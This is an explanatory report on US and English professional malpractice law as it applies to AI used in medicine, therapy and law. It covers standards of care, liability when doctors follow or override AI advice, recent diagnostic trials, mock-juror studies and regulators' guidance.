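# Professional malpractice standards for firms deploying AI in medicine, therapy and law

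## What is professional malpractice, and who can commit it?

Professional malpractice is negligence by a member of a profession, meaning care or advice that falls below the profession's standard and harms a patient or client. Doctors are the most familiar defendants, but therapists, lawyers, accountants and engineers can commit it too. In the United States, malpractice law is mostly state law, which judges have developed case by case and legislatures have narrowed by statute. States also run a separate licensing system and can revoke a professional's licence. Both systems developed around individual people who train, qualify and answer for their own work. Hospitals, clinics, law firms and app companies now use AI for part, and sometimes all, of that work, so courts and regulators have to decide which of the existing duties apply when AI does it.

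### What a licence does

Licensing reserves certain acts for licence holders, sets the conditions for getting a licence, and exposes holders to discipline. Each state's Medical Practice Act sets the requirements for practising medicine and gives a medical board the power to enforce them. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States* describes practice as a privilege, not an inherent right, which the people of a state grant through their elected representatives. State courts and bars license lawyers, and separate boards license psychologists and counsellors.

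In California, anyone who practises medicine without a valid certificate commits an offence, and only a natural person can hold one. The Medical Board of California's *Information Pertaining to the Practice of Medicine* lists decisions that only a doctor may make, including which diagnostic tests suit a condition and whether a patient needs a specialist. In the board's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of a bill on AI in health care, its staff therefore conclude that AI may not diagnose or treat anyone, though a doctor may use it as a tool.

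A licence's scope of practice is the range of activities it permits. A medical assistant in California, who needs no licence, may do routine, non-invasive tasks only while a supervising clinician is on the premises. By contrast, American medical licences do not distinguish between specialties, so a dermatologist's licence permits heart surgery. Doctors are restricted mainly by the standard of care, the level of skill and care that the law expects of a competent professional in the circumstances. Under the model statute in *A Guide to the Essentials of a Modern Medical Practice Act*, medicine is practised where the patient is, so the patient's state regulates a doctor who treats them by video.

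Boards act on complaints from patients, colleagues, hospitals and government agencies. Grounds for discipline include falling below the standard of care, fraud, neglect of a patient and poor record-keeping. FSMB's *About Physician Discipline* lists sanctions ranging from a compulsory training course to loss of the licence, with fines, reprimands and probation in between. According to the North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report*, the board opened 3,938 cases that year, its highest total ever, and substandard care was the main allegation in just over half of them.

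### The four elements of a claim

A licensing board can end a doctor's career, but its sanctions do not compensate the patient. A patient who wants compensation has to sue and prove four elements: the professional owed a duty of care, the professional breached that duty, the patient suffered real damage, and the breach caused the damage.

*Hall v. Hilbun*, decided by the Supreme Court of Mississippi in 1985, concerned a surgeon's care of a patient after an operation. In May 1978 Terry Hall went into hospital with abdominal pain. Glyn Hilbun, a general surgeon, operated on her blocked bowel around noon on a Saturday, stayed with her in the recovery room until she was awake and stable, and went home on call. He left routine orders for the nurses but did not tell them to call him if her vital signs changed. During the night her husband twice told nurses that she was having trouble breathing.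 By 4 a.m. her pulse was 140. Staff phoned Hilbun that night about the patient next door, but he did not ask about Hall and nobody mentioned her. She died of respiratory failure at about 5 a.m.

Duty is easy to show, because Hilbun had taken Hall on as a patient and testified that he follows his patients until they leave the hospital. To show breach, her husband relied on a retired surgeon from Cleveland, who thought that a competent surgeon would have checked on her that evening, if only by telephone, or would have told the nurses to call if her pulse went above a threshold such as 110. The damage was her death, and on causation the same witness believed that an experienced surgeon would in all probability have caught the lung complication in time to save her.

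The autopsy also found a surgical sponge in her abdomen. Leaving one there is among the clearest breaches in surgery, but it didn't help the claim because undisputed evidence showed that the sponge had not contributed to her death. The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the breach. The plaintiff need only show that each element is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50 per cent (Attaluri, Wirth and colleagues, 2023, *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit*). As the Mississippi court wrote, "A physician does not guarantee recovery," so a bad outcome alone does not prove malpractice.

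It is sometimes hard to tell whether a professional owes someone a duty of care. Attaluri and colleagues describe a doctor who gave advice over the telephone to the mother of a pregnant former patient, without speaking to the patient or examining her. The patient died of a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, and the court held the doctor liable because taking the call and offering an opinion were enough to create a doctor-patient relationship. In another case, a hospital worker gave a mother advice about her baby's fever but added that the hospital could not treat infants, and the court found no such relationship.

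Hall's husband lost at trial because the judge excluded both of his expert witnesses, specialists from Ohio, which left no case for a jury to hear. At the time, Mississippi followed a "locality rule", which measured doctors against others in the same area and admitted only experts who knew the local standard. On rehearing in 1985, the state's supreme court ordered a new trial and replaced the local standard with a national one of minimal competence. The new standard takes available resources into account, so a rural doctor is not at fault for failing to order a scan on a machine that the area does not have.

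In most malpractice cases, the standard of care is whatever the jury accepts from expert witnesses. The court in *Manda Griffin v. North Mississippi Medical Center Inc* required an expert to identify the standard and show how the defendant failed to meet it. The main exception is for obvious errors, such as leaving a sponge inside a patient. Each side hires and pays its own experts, which can bias their testimony. More than half the states also require plaintiffs to file an "affidavit of merit" with the complaint, a sworn statement that an expert supports the claim, according to a commentary on JD Supra. In January 2026 the US Supreme Court held unanimously that such a requirement does not apply in federal court, as SCOTUSblog's *Berk v. Choy* (2026) summarises.

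### Custom and reasonable care

An expert can testify to what members of the profession usually do, or to what a competent member ought to do. A doctor who followed usual practice has met the standard under a test of custom, but has only evidence of meeting it under a test of reasonable care.

Most defendants outside the professions face the test of reasonable care. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about tugboats that lacked radios to receive storm warnings. Few tug owners had fitted them, but Judge Learned Hand thought that was no defence, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". By the conventional account, doctors were privileged for most of the twentieth century because juries had to accept the medical profession's own customs as the standard of care.

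The Supreme Court of Washington's *Helling v. Carey* (1974) is the best-known departure from the rule that professional custom sets the standard of care. Barbara Helling had seen the same eye doctors for years before they tested her for glaucoma, and by then, at 32, she had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. The experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, of whom about one in 25,000 has the disease. The court still found the doctors negligent because the test was cheap, harmless and conclusive. One judge agreed with the result but objected to calling the doctors negligent because they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. The court confirmed in *Gates v. Jensen* that the *Helling* rule had survived a later statute.

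*Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) rejects the arguments that custom should set the standard because lay jurors cannot second-guess medicine and doctors can be trusted to put patients first. Good new practices can take a decade to spread, many old ones never had evidence behind them, and doctors have financial interests. Juries lean towards the doctor, and patients win only about half of the trials that independent medical reviewers think they should win. By Peters's count, some 40 per cent of states had moved to reasonable-care language by 2000, and many others apply custom loosely in practice.

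The American Law Institute, whose "Restatements" of the law many courts follow, has since changed its approach too. Its new text on medical malpractice defines the standard as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers". Custom still matters a great deal under this wording, but *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, a 2025 *JAMA* article, notes that juries may sometimes override it. For lawyers and other professions, an earlier Restatement still ties the standard to normal professional practice. English courts also rely largely on expert opinion to decide what practice is acceptable, while German judges scrutinise the experts more closely, according to *Malpractice in Radiology*.

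The choice of test matters a great deal for any new tool. Peters points out that a test based on custom protects people who follow common practice, even when that practice is out of date, and leaves early adopters exposed to liability. A clinic deciding whether to buy an AI system therefore faces somewhat different risks in Nebraska, where courts have kept the custom test, than in Washington.

### How liability reaches a firm

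So far the defendant has been a person. The traditional way to hold a firm liable is vicarious liability, which makes an employer answer for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. The patient still has to prove that somebody committed malpractice. The Cleveland surgeon in Hall's case also blamed the nurses, who called no one when her pulse hit 140. A hospital is vicariously liable for the negligence of nurses it employs. It is not normally vicariously liable for doctors who work there as independent contractors, but it can be liable for its own failures, such as careless selection of staff or equipment, under the separate doctrine of corporate negligence.

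Vicarious liability fits AI badly because a program is not an employee and cannot commit a wrong. If no human was careless, the firm is not vicariously liable.

Product liability instead makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from a product that is defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. For claims over faulty software, the record up to early 2024 was discouraging for plaintiffs. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), a brief by Neel Guha and Michelle Mello for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions on physical injury from AI or other software. Courts had hesitated to treat software as a product because it is not tangible. Federal clearance of a medical device can block some claims in state courts. Most states also require the plaintiff to show that a safer design was reasonably available, which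 is hard when the model is opaque.

### Why a company cannot simply get a licence

In most states, hospitals and AI companies cannot hold medical licences. The "corporate practice of medicine" doctrine bars corporations from practising medicine and, with exceptions, from employing doctors to do it. California's statute denies corporations any "professional rights, privileges, or powers". The state's attorney general reasoned in a 1982 opinion that licensing depends on "personal qualification, responsibility and sanction" (quoted in a presentation by the Medical Board of California, 2015). The American Medical Association's brief *Corporate practice of medicine* also raises the concern that a company's duty to its shareholders may conflict with a doctor's duty to patients. Most states similarly forbid lawyers to share fees with non-lawyers or to practise in firms that non-lawyers own.

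The rule has large exceptions. Every state allows professional corporations, which members of the profession own wholly or mainly, and many let hospitals employ doctors as long as the hospital does not direct their medical judgement. Companies also get around the rule by having a management company run the business and install a "friendly physician" as the practice's owner on paper. In 2024 hospitals and corporate entities employed almost 80 per cent of American physicians, according to Georgetown CHIR's *Oregon’s Multi-Pronged Approach to Corporate Influence in Physician Practices*. Oregon banned the friendly-physician arrangement in 2025 but gave no state agency the job of enforcing the ban, so enforcement depends on private lawsuits. Digital-health companies widely use the same pairing of management company and doctor-owned practice, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

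The doctrine has not kept corporations out of medicine, but it still reserves clinical decisions for licensed people, at least on paper. California's medical board defines those decisions broadly. Its list of matters that need a doctor's approval includes the choice of medical equipment, which on its face would cover a diagnostic AI system. Doctors who lend their names to a company risk losing their licences. The court in *Steinsmith v. Medical Board* (2000) quoted a warning from the board that helping unlicensed people to practise can lead to revocation.

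### Four routes and three kinds of firm

A firm that uses or sells AI can be called to account in four ways.

| Route | Who brings it | What it can yield |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing-board action | The board, usually after a complaint | Training orders, fines, limits on a licence or its loss; court orders against unlicensed practice |
| Negligence suit | The injured patient or client, or the family | Damages, usually through a settlement |
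| Product suit | The injured person, against the maker or seller | Damages |
| Consumer-protection enforcement | Usually a state attorney general or a consumer agency | Court orders to stop, civil penalties, sometimes refunds |

Licensing boards have the most power over licence holders and generally need a court to act against anyone else. California's medical board can ask a judge to stop unlicensed practice, and a 2025 statute, AB 489, expressly lets the state's health boards act against companies that develop or deploy AI that falsely implies it is licensed. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025), the board's staff thought it already had that power.

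Negligence suits pay more, but their outcomes are weaker evidence of fault because insurers often settle to limit costs. Many states cap damages for pain and suffering. In California, the cap for cases where the patient survives rises in steps from $350,000 in 2023 to $750,000 in 2033. A national data bank, which hospitals can check before hiring, records settlements paid on behalf of a named doctor but not those paid in an institution's name. Attaluri and colleagues call this gap the "corporate shield".

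Consumer-protection law usually targets deceptive or unfair business conduct, so a case doesn't require a licensed defendant or an injured patient. Penalties can be modest. For example, the April 2026 version of AB 1979, the California bill on AI in health care, treated violations as unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 each.

How far each route applies depends on the firm's relationship to the patient or client. A hospital, clinic or law firm that employs licensed professionals and gives them AI is the most exposed. Its professionals can lose their licences, it is liable for their negligence, and it owes some duties of its own. In AI regulation, it is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI product with patients, clients or the public.

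A developer that sells AI to those professionals usually has no patients. If a patient is injured, the developer can point to the judgement of the licensed person who used its product. The main legal risk it faces from patients is product liability. Its contract with the buyer may decide who ultimately pays, so Stanford HAI advises health-care organisations to negotiate these agreements carefully.

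A company that offers AI directly to the public, such as a therapy chatbot or an app that drafts legal documents, is often both developer and deployer. If it employs no licensed professionals, regulators have no licence to revoke, and the company can't be liable for an employee's malpractice. It can still face product liability suits, consumer-protection enforcement and action under the laws against unlicensed practice. Whether a court would hold such a company to a professional's standard of care is unsettled.

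## When does a doctor who follows or overrides AI fall below the standard of care?

For an American doctor accused of malpractice, the treatment the patient received usually matters more than what an AI system recommended. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) reached that conclusion in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* by applying ordinary malpractice rules to medical AI, which then had almost no case law. Their analysis is still a useful starting point, but the American Law Institute has since rewritten the standard of care, and experiments suggest that jurors give the AI's advice more weight than the analysis does.

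### Eight scenarios

Their example is a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely uses an AI tool to help set the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The tool recommends either the standard dose or an unusual one. Its advice is either right or wrong for this patient, and the doctor either follows it or gives the other dose. That makes eight scenarios, and she is injured in the four where she gets the wrong dose.

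| AI recommends | Advice is | Doctor | Dose given | Patient | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Right | Follows | Standard | Unharmed | No |
| Standard dose | Right | Rejects | Unusual | Injured | Yes |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Follows | Standard | Injured | No |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Rejects | Unusual | Unharmed | No |
| Unusual dose | Right | Follows | Unusual | Unharmed | No |
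| Unusual dose | Right | Rejects | Standard | Injured | No |
| Unusual dose | Wrong | Follows | Unusual | Injured | Yes |
| Unusual dose | Wrong | Rejects | Standard | Unharmed | No |

The patient is injured in four of the eight scenarios, but the doctor is liable only in the two where the doctor gave the unusual dose. The result is the same whether the AI recommended that dose or advised against it. So a doctor can't defend unusual treatment by showing that the AI recommended it, and a patient who received the usual treatment can't win by showing that the doctor ignored the AI's advice.

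This gives doctors a poor incentive. Suppose that a tool's unusual recommendations are right nine times out of ten. A doctor who follows them for 100 patients injures 10 and risks liability to all 10, while a doctor who gives all 100 the standard dose injures 90 and risks liability to none. Few doctors would knowingly practise the second way, but it is legally safer.

Price and his co-authors therefore advised that the "safest" way to use AI was "as a confirmatory tool" (quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*). They acknowledged the drawback that doctors have the least legal reason to use AI where it could most improve on usual care. Sara Gerke, one of the three, was still giving the same advice in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), though she expected jurors to become more accepting as the tools grew more accurate and more common.

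The scenarios leave out the many conditions that have more than one accepted treatment, where courts commonly protect a doctor who follows a respectable minority of the profession. They also leave out doctors who follow AI in a setting where nobody has tested it. David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, warns in Physicians Practice's *Tech at warp speed* (2026) against assuming that a tool validated for one use will work in another.

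The scenarios also fit treatment decisions better than scan readings. An oncologist who distrusts the AI can fall back on a standard dose, but a radiologist looking for a brain bleed has no equivalent default. A radiologist who misses a bleed falls below the standard of care if a competent colleague would have seen it. If the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist dismissed the flag, the patient's lawyer has evidence that the bleed was visible and that the radiologist had a reason to look again. Overriding AI is therefore riskier in diagnosis than the table suggests.

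### What the 2024 restatement changes

In May 2024 the American Law Institute's members approved its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice, which bases the standard of care on what similar doctors regard as competent. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) lists the circumstances that count under the new text, including the state of medical knowledge, the treatment options available at the time, the resources in that practice setting, and anything the provider told the patient or the public about its level of care. A clinic that advertises AI-assisted diagnosis may therefore be held to what it advertised.

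The drafters argued over how much weight to give custom. According to Peters, who advised them, an early draft treated custom as at least "presumptively" setting the standard. The fierce opposition came from the plaintiffs' side, which thought that custom still counted for too much, though Peters had expected defence lawyers to complain that the new test went too far. The drafters dropped the presumption in January 2024, but the comments still describe prevailing practice as usually competent.

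The restatement's new test could change the outcome for the oncologist who rejects correct advice and gives the standard dose. Under a strict test of custom, that doctor wins by showing that colleagues customarily give the same dose. Under the restatement, the patient can still win if an expert persuades the jury that oncologists themselves would consider it incompetent to ignore a well-tested tool. The restatement also helps a doctor who follows unusual advice that turns out to be wrong, because that doctor can argue that competent colleagues would accept the dose, even if few would have chosen it.

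In both examples the expert has to describe what the profession regards as competent, even if a lay juror would prefer a different standard. The drafters rejected the phrase "reasonable physician", and Peters suspects they feared it would let juries invent their own medical norms.

The restatement allows, but does not require, a finding of proper care when a doctor proves they followed an authoritative practice guideline. A patient cannot establish a breach just by showing that the doctor departed from one. If a radiology society recommended AI for reading mammograms, its guideline would help radiologists who used AI defend their care, but it would not by itself prove that those who didn't had breached the standard.

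Each state decides whether to adopt any of this. According to Healthcare Perspectives Blog, no known reported opinion had examined the restatement by March 2025. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* volume on malpractice is now on sale, and *Supreme Court Cites Torts 3d* (Hunter, 2026) reports that the US Supreme Court cited it in March 2026 in *Chiles v. Salazar*. That case concerned free speech and a Colorado law, so the citation does not make the restatement's standard of care binding. Many states would need to change little to adopt that standard, though. Peters cites a survey of jury instructions by another of the project's advisers, who found that most states already tell jurors to apply a "reasonably prudent physician" test or something close to it.

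### When could not using AI be negligent?

A patient may argue that a doctor who never consulted AI fell below the standard of care because a competent doctor would have consulted it. The classic precedent for that argument is the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York, and each lost a barge in a gale off the New Jersey coast. With working radios, the crews would have heard the storm warnings in time to shelter at the Delaware Breakwater.

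Judge Hand found that tug owners had no custom on radios, since "some had them, some did not", so he didn't have to overrule one. Because some owners had thought a radio necessary, he was willing to call them right and "the others too slack". The closest parallel for a patient suing over unused AI would therefore be a specialty whose members have split over using it, which is a less demanding condition than near-universal use.

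In a later case, *Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand reduced the idea to a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Applying the formula to *Helling v. Carey*, the glaucoma case, shows how demanding the Washington court's ruling was. With one case in every 25,000 patients under 40, a test with an illustrative price of $10 would cost $250,000 for each case it found, before any follow-up. Reasonable people might still think that worth paying to save someone's sight. The Supreme Court of Washington did not make this calculation. It reasoned that the one patient in 25,000 deserved the same protection as patients over 40, ruled the doctors negligent as a matter of law, and sent the case back only to determine damages.

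*Helling* is a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears. The pressure test involved no judgement, whereas an AI system that reads scans will miss some disease and raise some false alarms, each of which may lead to more tests. Other courts have also shown little interest in following the ruling. A comment in the new restatement calls it "anomalous", and Healthcare Perspectives Blog found that no reported New Jersey decision had cited it.

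*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) makes the fullest argument that doctors will have to use AI. It predicts that a machine-learning system will one day diagnose some class of disease better than doctors do, with a statistically significant gain such as fewer missed cases and no more false alarms. American negligence law has long required people to adopt safer technology once it is available at reasonable cost, and doctors' special protections have been fading. So a doctor or hospital that diagnoses without the superior system, and has no good excuse, will risk losing a malpractice suit if the diagnosis is wrong. Insurers and hospitals will anticipate this and require doctors to use the system.

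Froomkin and colleagues argue that a doctor and a machine together may at first do better than either alone, because they make different mistakes. They cite a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk and suitable for treatment at home. Those patients had done well in the data only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, and any doctor would have spotted the error. While the pair does better, the standard of care should require both. Once the machine alone does as well as the pair, it will meet the standard by itself, and a doctor who overrides it will be taking what Froomkin and colleagues call "a terrible malpractice risk".

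They do not welcome this, because fewer doctors would train in the specialty, leaving fewer people to check the machine or produce the data to improve it. They propose changing the law so that the standard of care requires a doctor's meaningful participation, even at extra cost. This proposal assumes that the doctor's participation does some good, which trials of clinicians checking AI have tested.

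Critics mostly dispute how soon doctors will have a duty to use AI, and some dispute that better statistics can create such a duty at all. Simon, in Physicians Practice, thinks that not using AI becomes a breach only when AI is pervasive in a specialty, and he expects that to happen "in fits and starts". The economist Anton Korinek agrees that AI is on the way to becoming a professional standard but says in Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation* that medicine is "not quite there yet". An American Medical Association survey in 2024 found that 66 per cent of doctors used AI, up from 38 per cent a year earlier. That figure covers AI of every kind, including software that writes up notes, so it is weak evidence of how many doctors use AI to diagnose.

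Hall, one of the restatement's drafters, argues more generally in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* that malpractice law follows changes in medicine gradually and is badly suited to leading them. Judges wait for a practice to spread before they require it. The protection for respectable minorities slows the law further, since doctors who keep to older methods can rely on it for years after most of their colleagues have switched to newer ones.

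A rural clinic that cannot afford an AI system has a better excuse for not using one than a teaching hospital that has bought one and leaves it switched off. Froomkin and colleagues accept that cost and setting will affect how fast the law moves toward requiring such systems, but not the direction. They expected the requirement to come only "a short while" after machines outperformed doctors, which looks too soon on the evidence so far. Their view of the direction has held up better, and the trials supporting it are now much stronger than those they had in 2019.

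### What can the newest trials prove?

Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study the company published in *Science* in October. Microsoft's AI system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist doctors diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time and the doctors, who had reference materials, 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent.

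The second result matters more for malpractice, because hardly any patient resembles a case from the *New England Journal*. It also bears on causation, since a patient whose doctor missed a diagnosis would have to show that the AI would more likely than not have caught it. In the emergency cases the doctors were wrong 53 per cent of the time and the AI 20 per cent. Even if the doctors also got wrong every case that the AI did, the AI would still have been right in 33 of every 53 cases that the doctors missed, or 62 per cent. That would meet the more-likely-than-not standard, provided that the doctors and the AI faced the same cases and that an earlier diagnosis would have prevented the injury.

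However, the study that compared MAI-DxO with doctors used simulated patients, who answer every question and cannot be harmed by an unnecessary test. A jury would also want to know how doctors who use the system compare with doctors who don't, which the study did not test. A hospital could not tell from these results how many injuries it would prevent by buying MAI-DxO.

The Swedish mammography trial is much closer to ordinary practice. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but chance could explain that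 difference. Interim results had shown that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

Results like these weaken the excuse that AI is unproven or too expensive, at least for screening programmes like Sweden's. They support having radiologists work with AI, but do not show that AI could replace them. American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so the trial did not test AI against the practice an American jury would judge.

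The trial also shows how a patient might prove a breach and still lose. Ordinary reading missed 26.2 per cent of the cancers, and AI-supported reading missed 19.5 per cent. If radiologists using AI miss only cancers they would also miss without it, AI would catch 6.7 of every 26.2 cancers that ordinary reading misses, or about a quarter. A woman whose cancer was missed could not show from that figure alone that AI would more likely than not have caught it. Her case would be stronger if the clinic ran the AI on her old images and it found the tumour, or if her state compensates patients for a lost chance of a better outcome, a doctrine that has its own section in the restatement.

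### How mock jurors judge the doctor

Most claims settle, but lawyers on both sides consider what a jury would do when they settle. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, ran the first experiment on this question, using the ovarian cancer example. In March 2020 they recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and gave each of them one of four stories. The AI recommended either a standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual one of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every story. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

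Participants rated the doctor who accepted standard advice as the most reasonable, at 5.77, and the doctor who rejected it as the least, at 3.87. Both results fit the 2019 analysis. The other two do not, because under that analysis a doctor who accepts unusual advice is liable and one who rejects it and gives the standard dose is safe. Participants rated the doctor who accepted the unusual advice as slightly more reasonable, at 5.09 compared with 4.55. They seem to have given credit both for standard care and for following the AI.

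The gap between those two scores was small. Unlike real jurors, the participants did not deliberate or hear from experts, such as a defence expert who could explain why five times the normal dose alarmed the doctor. The researchers excluded about a third of the participants, nearly all for failing comprehension checks, but the results were much the same with everyone included. The experiment covered only doctors whose hospital already used AI, so it doesn't show whether a hospital would be safer without any. Still, it suggests that rejecting unusual advice protects a doctor less than the 2019 analysis implies.

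AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) summarises a randomised study in *NEJM AI* (2025) in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had flagged the abnormality. Bernstein told AJMC that radiologists fare worse when they contradict a correct AI than when they make the same mistake without AI. He suggested that this is because people think AI is more accurate than it is.

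If he is right, evidence about the AI's accuracy should help the defence, and participants did side with the patient less often when they learned the system's error rates. One such rate is the false discovery rate, the share of the AI's flags that are wrong. A radiologist who dismissed a flag looks much less careless to jurors who know that most flags are false than to jurors who imagine that flags are nearly always right.

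A later study in *Nature Health* compared jurors' views of a radiologist who read a CT scan once, with the AI's result available, and one who read it first without AI and then again with the AI's feedback. Jurors were more favourable to the radiologist who read it twice, perhaps because a first reading without AI shows independent judgement. But reading twice takes longer, and saving time is one of the purposes of using AI.

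These experiments share most of the limits of the 2020 one, as they rely on short written cases and individual opinions. They also measure perceptions of fault, which an appeal court could still overrule as a matter of law. But like the analysis of scan reading above, they suggest that a radiologist is in the worst position after overriding a correct warning without recording why.

### The same facts in England

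English judges would reach many of the same results by different reasoning. In *Bolam* (1957), doctors gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint, and he was severely injured. Medical opinion at the time accepted more than one way of giving the treatment, and the court held that doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis and that experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. The doctors in that case had not intubated a child, who died, but they won because the judges found the medical reasoning defensible.

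An English oncologist who gives the standard dose against the AI's correct advice would almost certainly have the support of a responsible body of medical opinion. The patient could then win only under *Bolitho*, by showing that the usual dose had become illogical given what the tool could do. An oncologist who follows unusual AI advice that proves wrong is better protected than under a strict test of custom, because the supporting body of opinion need not be a majority. But medical experts must support the dose itself, and the AI's recommendation does not count as that support.

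On the facts of *Helling*, the eye doctors would easily have met the *Bolam* test by following usual practice. Their patient would have needed to argue that withholding the glaucoma test was illogical when the alternative was blindness. English courts have accepted a similar argument. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) notes that judges applying *Bolitho* in *Marriott* (1999) were willing to find it indefensible not to refer a patient for available diagnostic technology, although the chance of serious harm was small.

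English law also differs from American law on guidelines. Doctors in England who depart from guidance by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) need an explanation, and a court may infer negligence if they have none. If NICE told hospitals to use a particular AI system, a patient could use that guidance against a doctor who ignored it. The American restatement would not permit this.

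Berz nevertheless rejects the idea that better average accuracy creates a duty to use AI. A system can be better overall but worse for a minority group, and a doctor who cannot see how it reached an answer cannot tell whether it works well for the patient being treated. Berz would impose the duty only when an institution has validated the tool and doctors have enough information to question its individual outputs. No English court has adopted this proposal. It may be too demanding, since doctors already prescribe some drugs on the basis of good trials even though nobody fully understands how the drugs work. Berz argues more convincingly that a court may draw conclusions against a hospital or developer that failed to keep or disclose records of what its AI did.

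### What courts have decided

No reported decision in either country appears to settle whether a doctor was negligent for following an AI recommendation, overriding one or failing to seek one. In May 2026 an executive at The Doctors Company, the largest doctor-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, told Physicians Practice that the law does not clearly divide responsibility among the doctor, the health system and the developer. For now, she said, the main risk falls on doctors, who make the decision and sign the record.

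*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, cites a report by the ethicist Daniel Sokol that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has begun to receive claims that identify AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has also received referrals about misuse of AI. We can't yet infer from either the claims or the referrals what the standard of care requires. In the meantime, Sokol advises doctors to have a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, other than that the system produced it, and to write that reason down.

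## What do medical and mental-health regulators tell practitioners who use AI?

American medical regulators give doctors much the same advice as Sokol, which is to have a reason and record it. Their fullest statement is *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, a policy that the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) adopted in April 2024. Bodies for psychologists, counsellors and nurses also hold the clinician responsible, and the counselling boards go further on consent. Very little of this guidance is binding by itself. Its force depends on who issued it and on whether a licensing board, court, accreditor or legislature takes it up.

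### Who issues the guidance

FSMB's 69 member boards, not FSMB itself, license and discipline doctors. One of FSMB's lawyers, speaking personally, explained this to regulators in *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (Sherman, 2026). Counselling boards have a similar federation, the American Association of State Counseling Boards (AASCB). A memo to California's behavioural sciences board, *Consideration of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation and Disclosure Requirements* (Helms, 2025), reproduces AASCB's guidance.

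The American Medical Association (AMA) and the American Psychological Association (APA) are professional associations and cannot take away a licence. The Joint Commission, a non-profit that accredits hospitals, wrote *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians.

| Issuer | Guidance on AI | Written for | Likeliest route to enforcement |
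|---|---|---|---|
| FSMB | Policy, 2024 | Medical boards and doctors | Discipline by member boards |
| AASCB | Guidance, 2024 | Counselling boards and counsellors | Discipline by member boards |
| APA | Ethical guidance and a health advisory, 2025 | Psychologists; the advisory also addresses the public, developers and lawmakers | State boards that apply its ethics code |
| AMA | Policies, 2026 | Lawmakers and regulators | New statutes and rules |
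| Joint Commission and CHAI | Guidance, 2025; certification, 2026 | Health-care organisations | Certification, and possibly accreditation later |

### Responsibility for the decision

Under the FSMB policy, a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding properly to its recommendations. The doctor should be ready to give a reason for following a recommendation, and should document the reason for departing from one and be prepared to defend that choice if the patient does badly. FSMB regards a failure to apply human judgement to any AI output as a violation of professional duty, and even a good result may not excuse a doctor who simply did what the AI recommended.

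Boards can therefore discipline a doctor for careless practice before it hurts anyone, whereas a patient who received the right treatment has no injury to sue over. In the 2019 analysis by Price, Gerke and Cohen, an oncologist who rejects an AI's correct but unusual advice and gives the standard dose is not liable. A board that applied the FSMB policy would still require the oncologist to explain the rejection and produce a note of it. Gerke was one of two outside experts on the committee behind the policy.

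The FSMB's policy states that a doctor's reason for disagreeing with AI should generally be that following the recommendation would fall below the standard of care. This goes too far if boards take it literally, because many conditions have two or more acceptable treatments. If the AI recommends one and the doctor prefers another because the patient dreads a particular side effect, the doctor can't honestly call the AI's choice substandard. The word "generally" leaves room for such cases, and without it the policy would give software more authority than a consulting colleague has.

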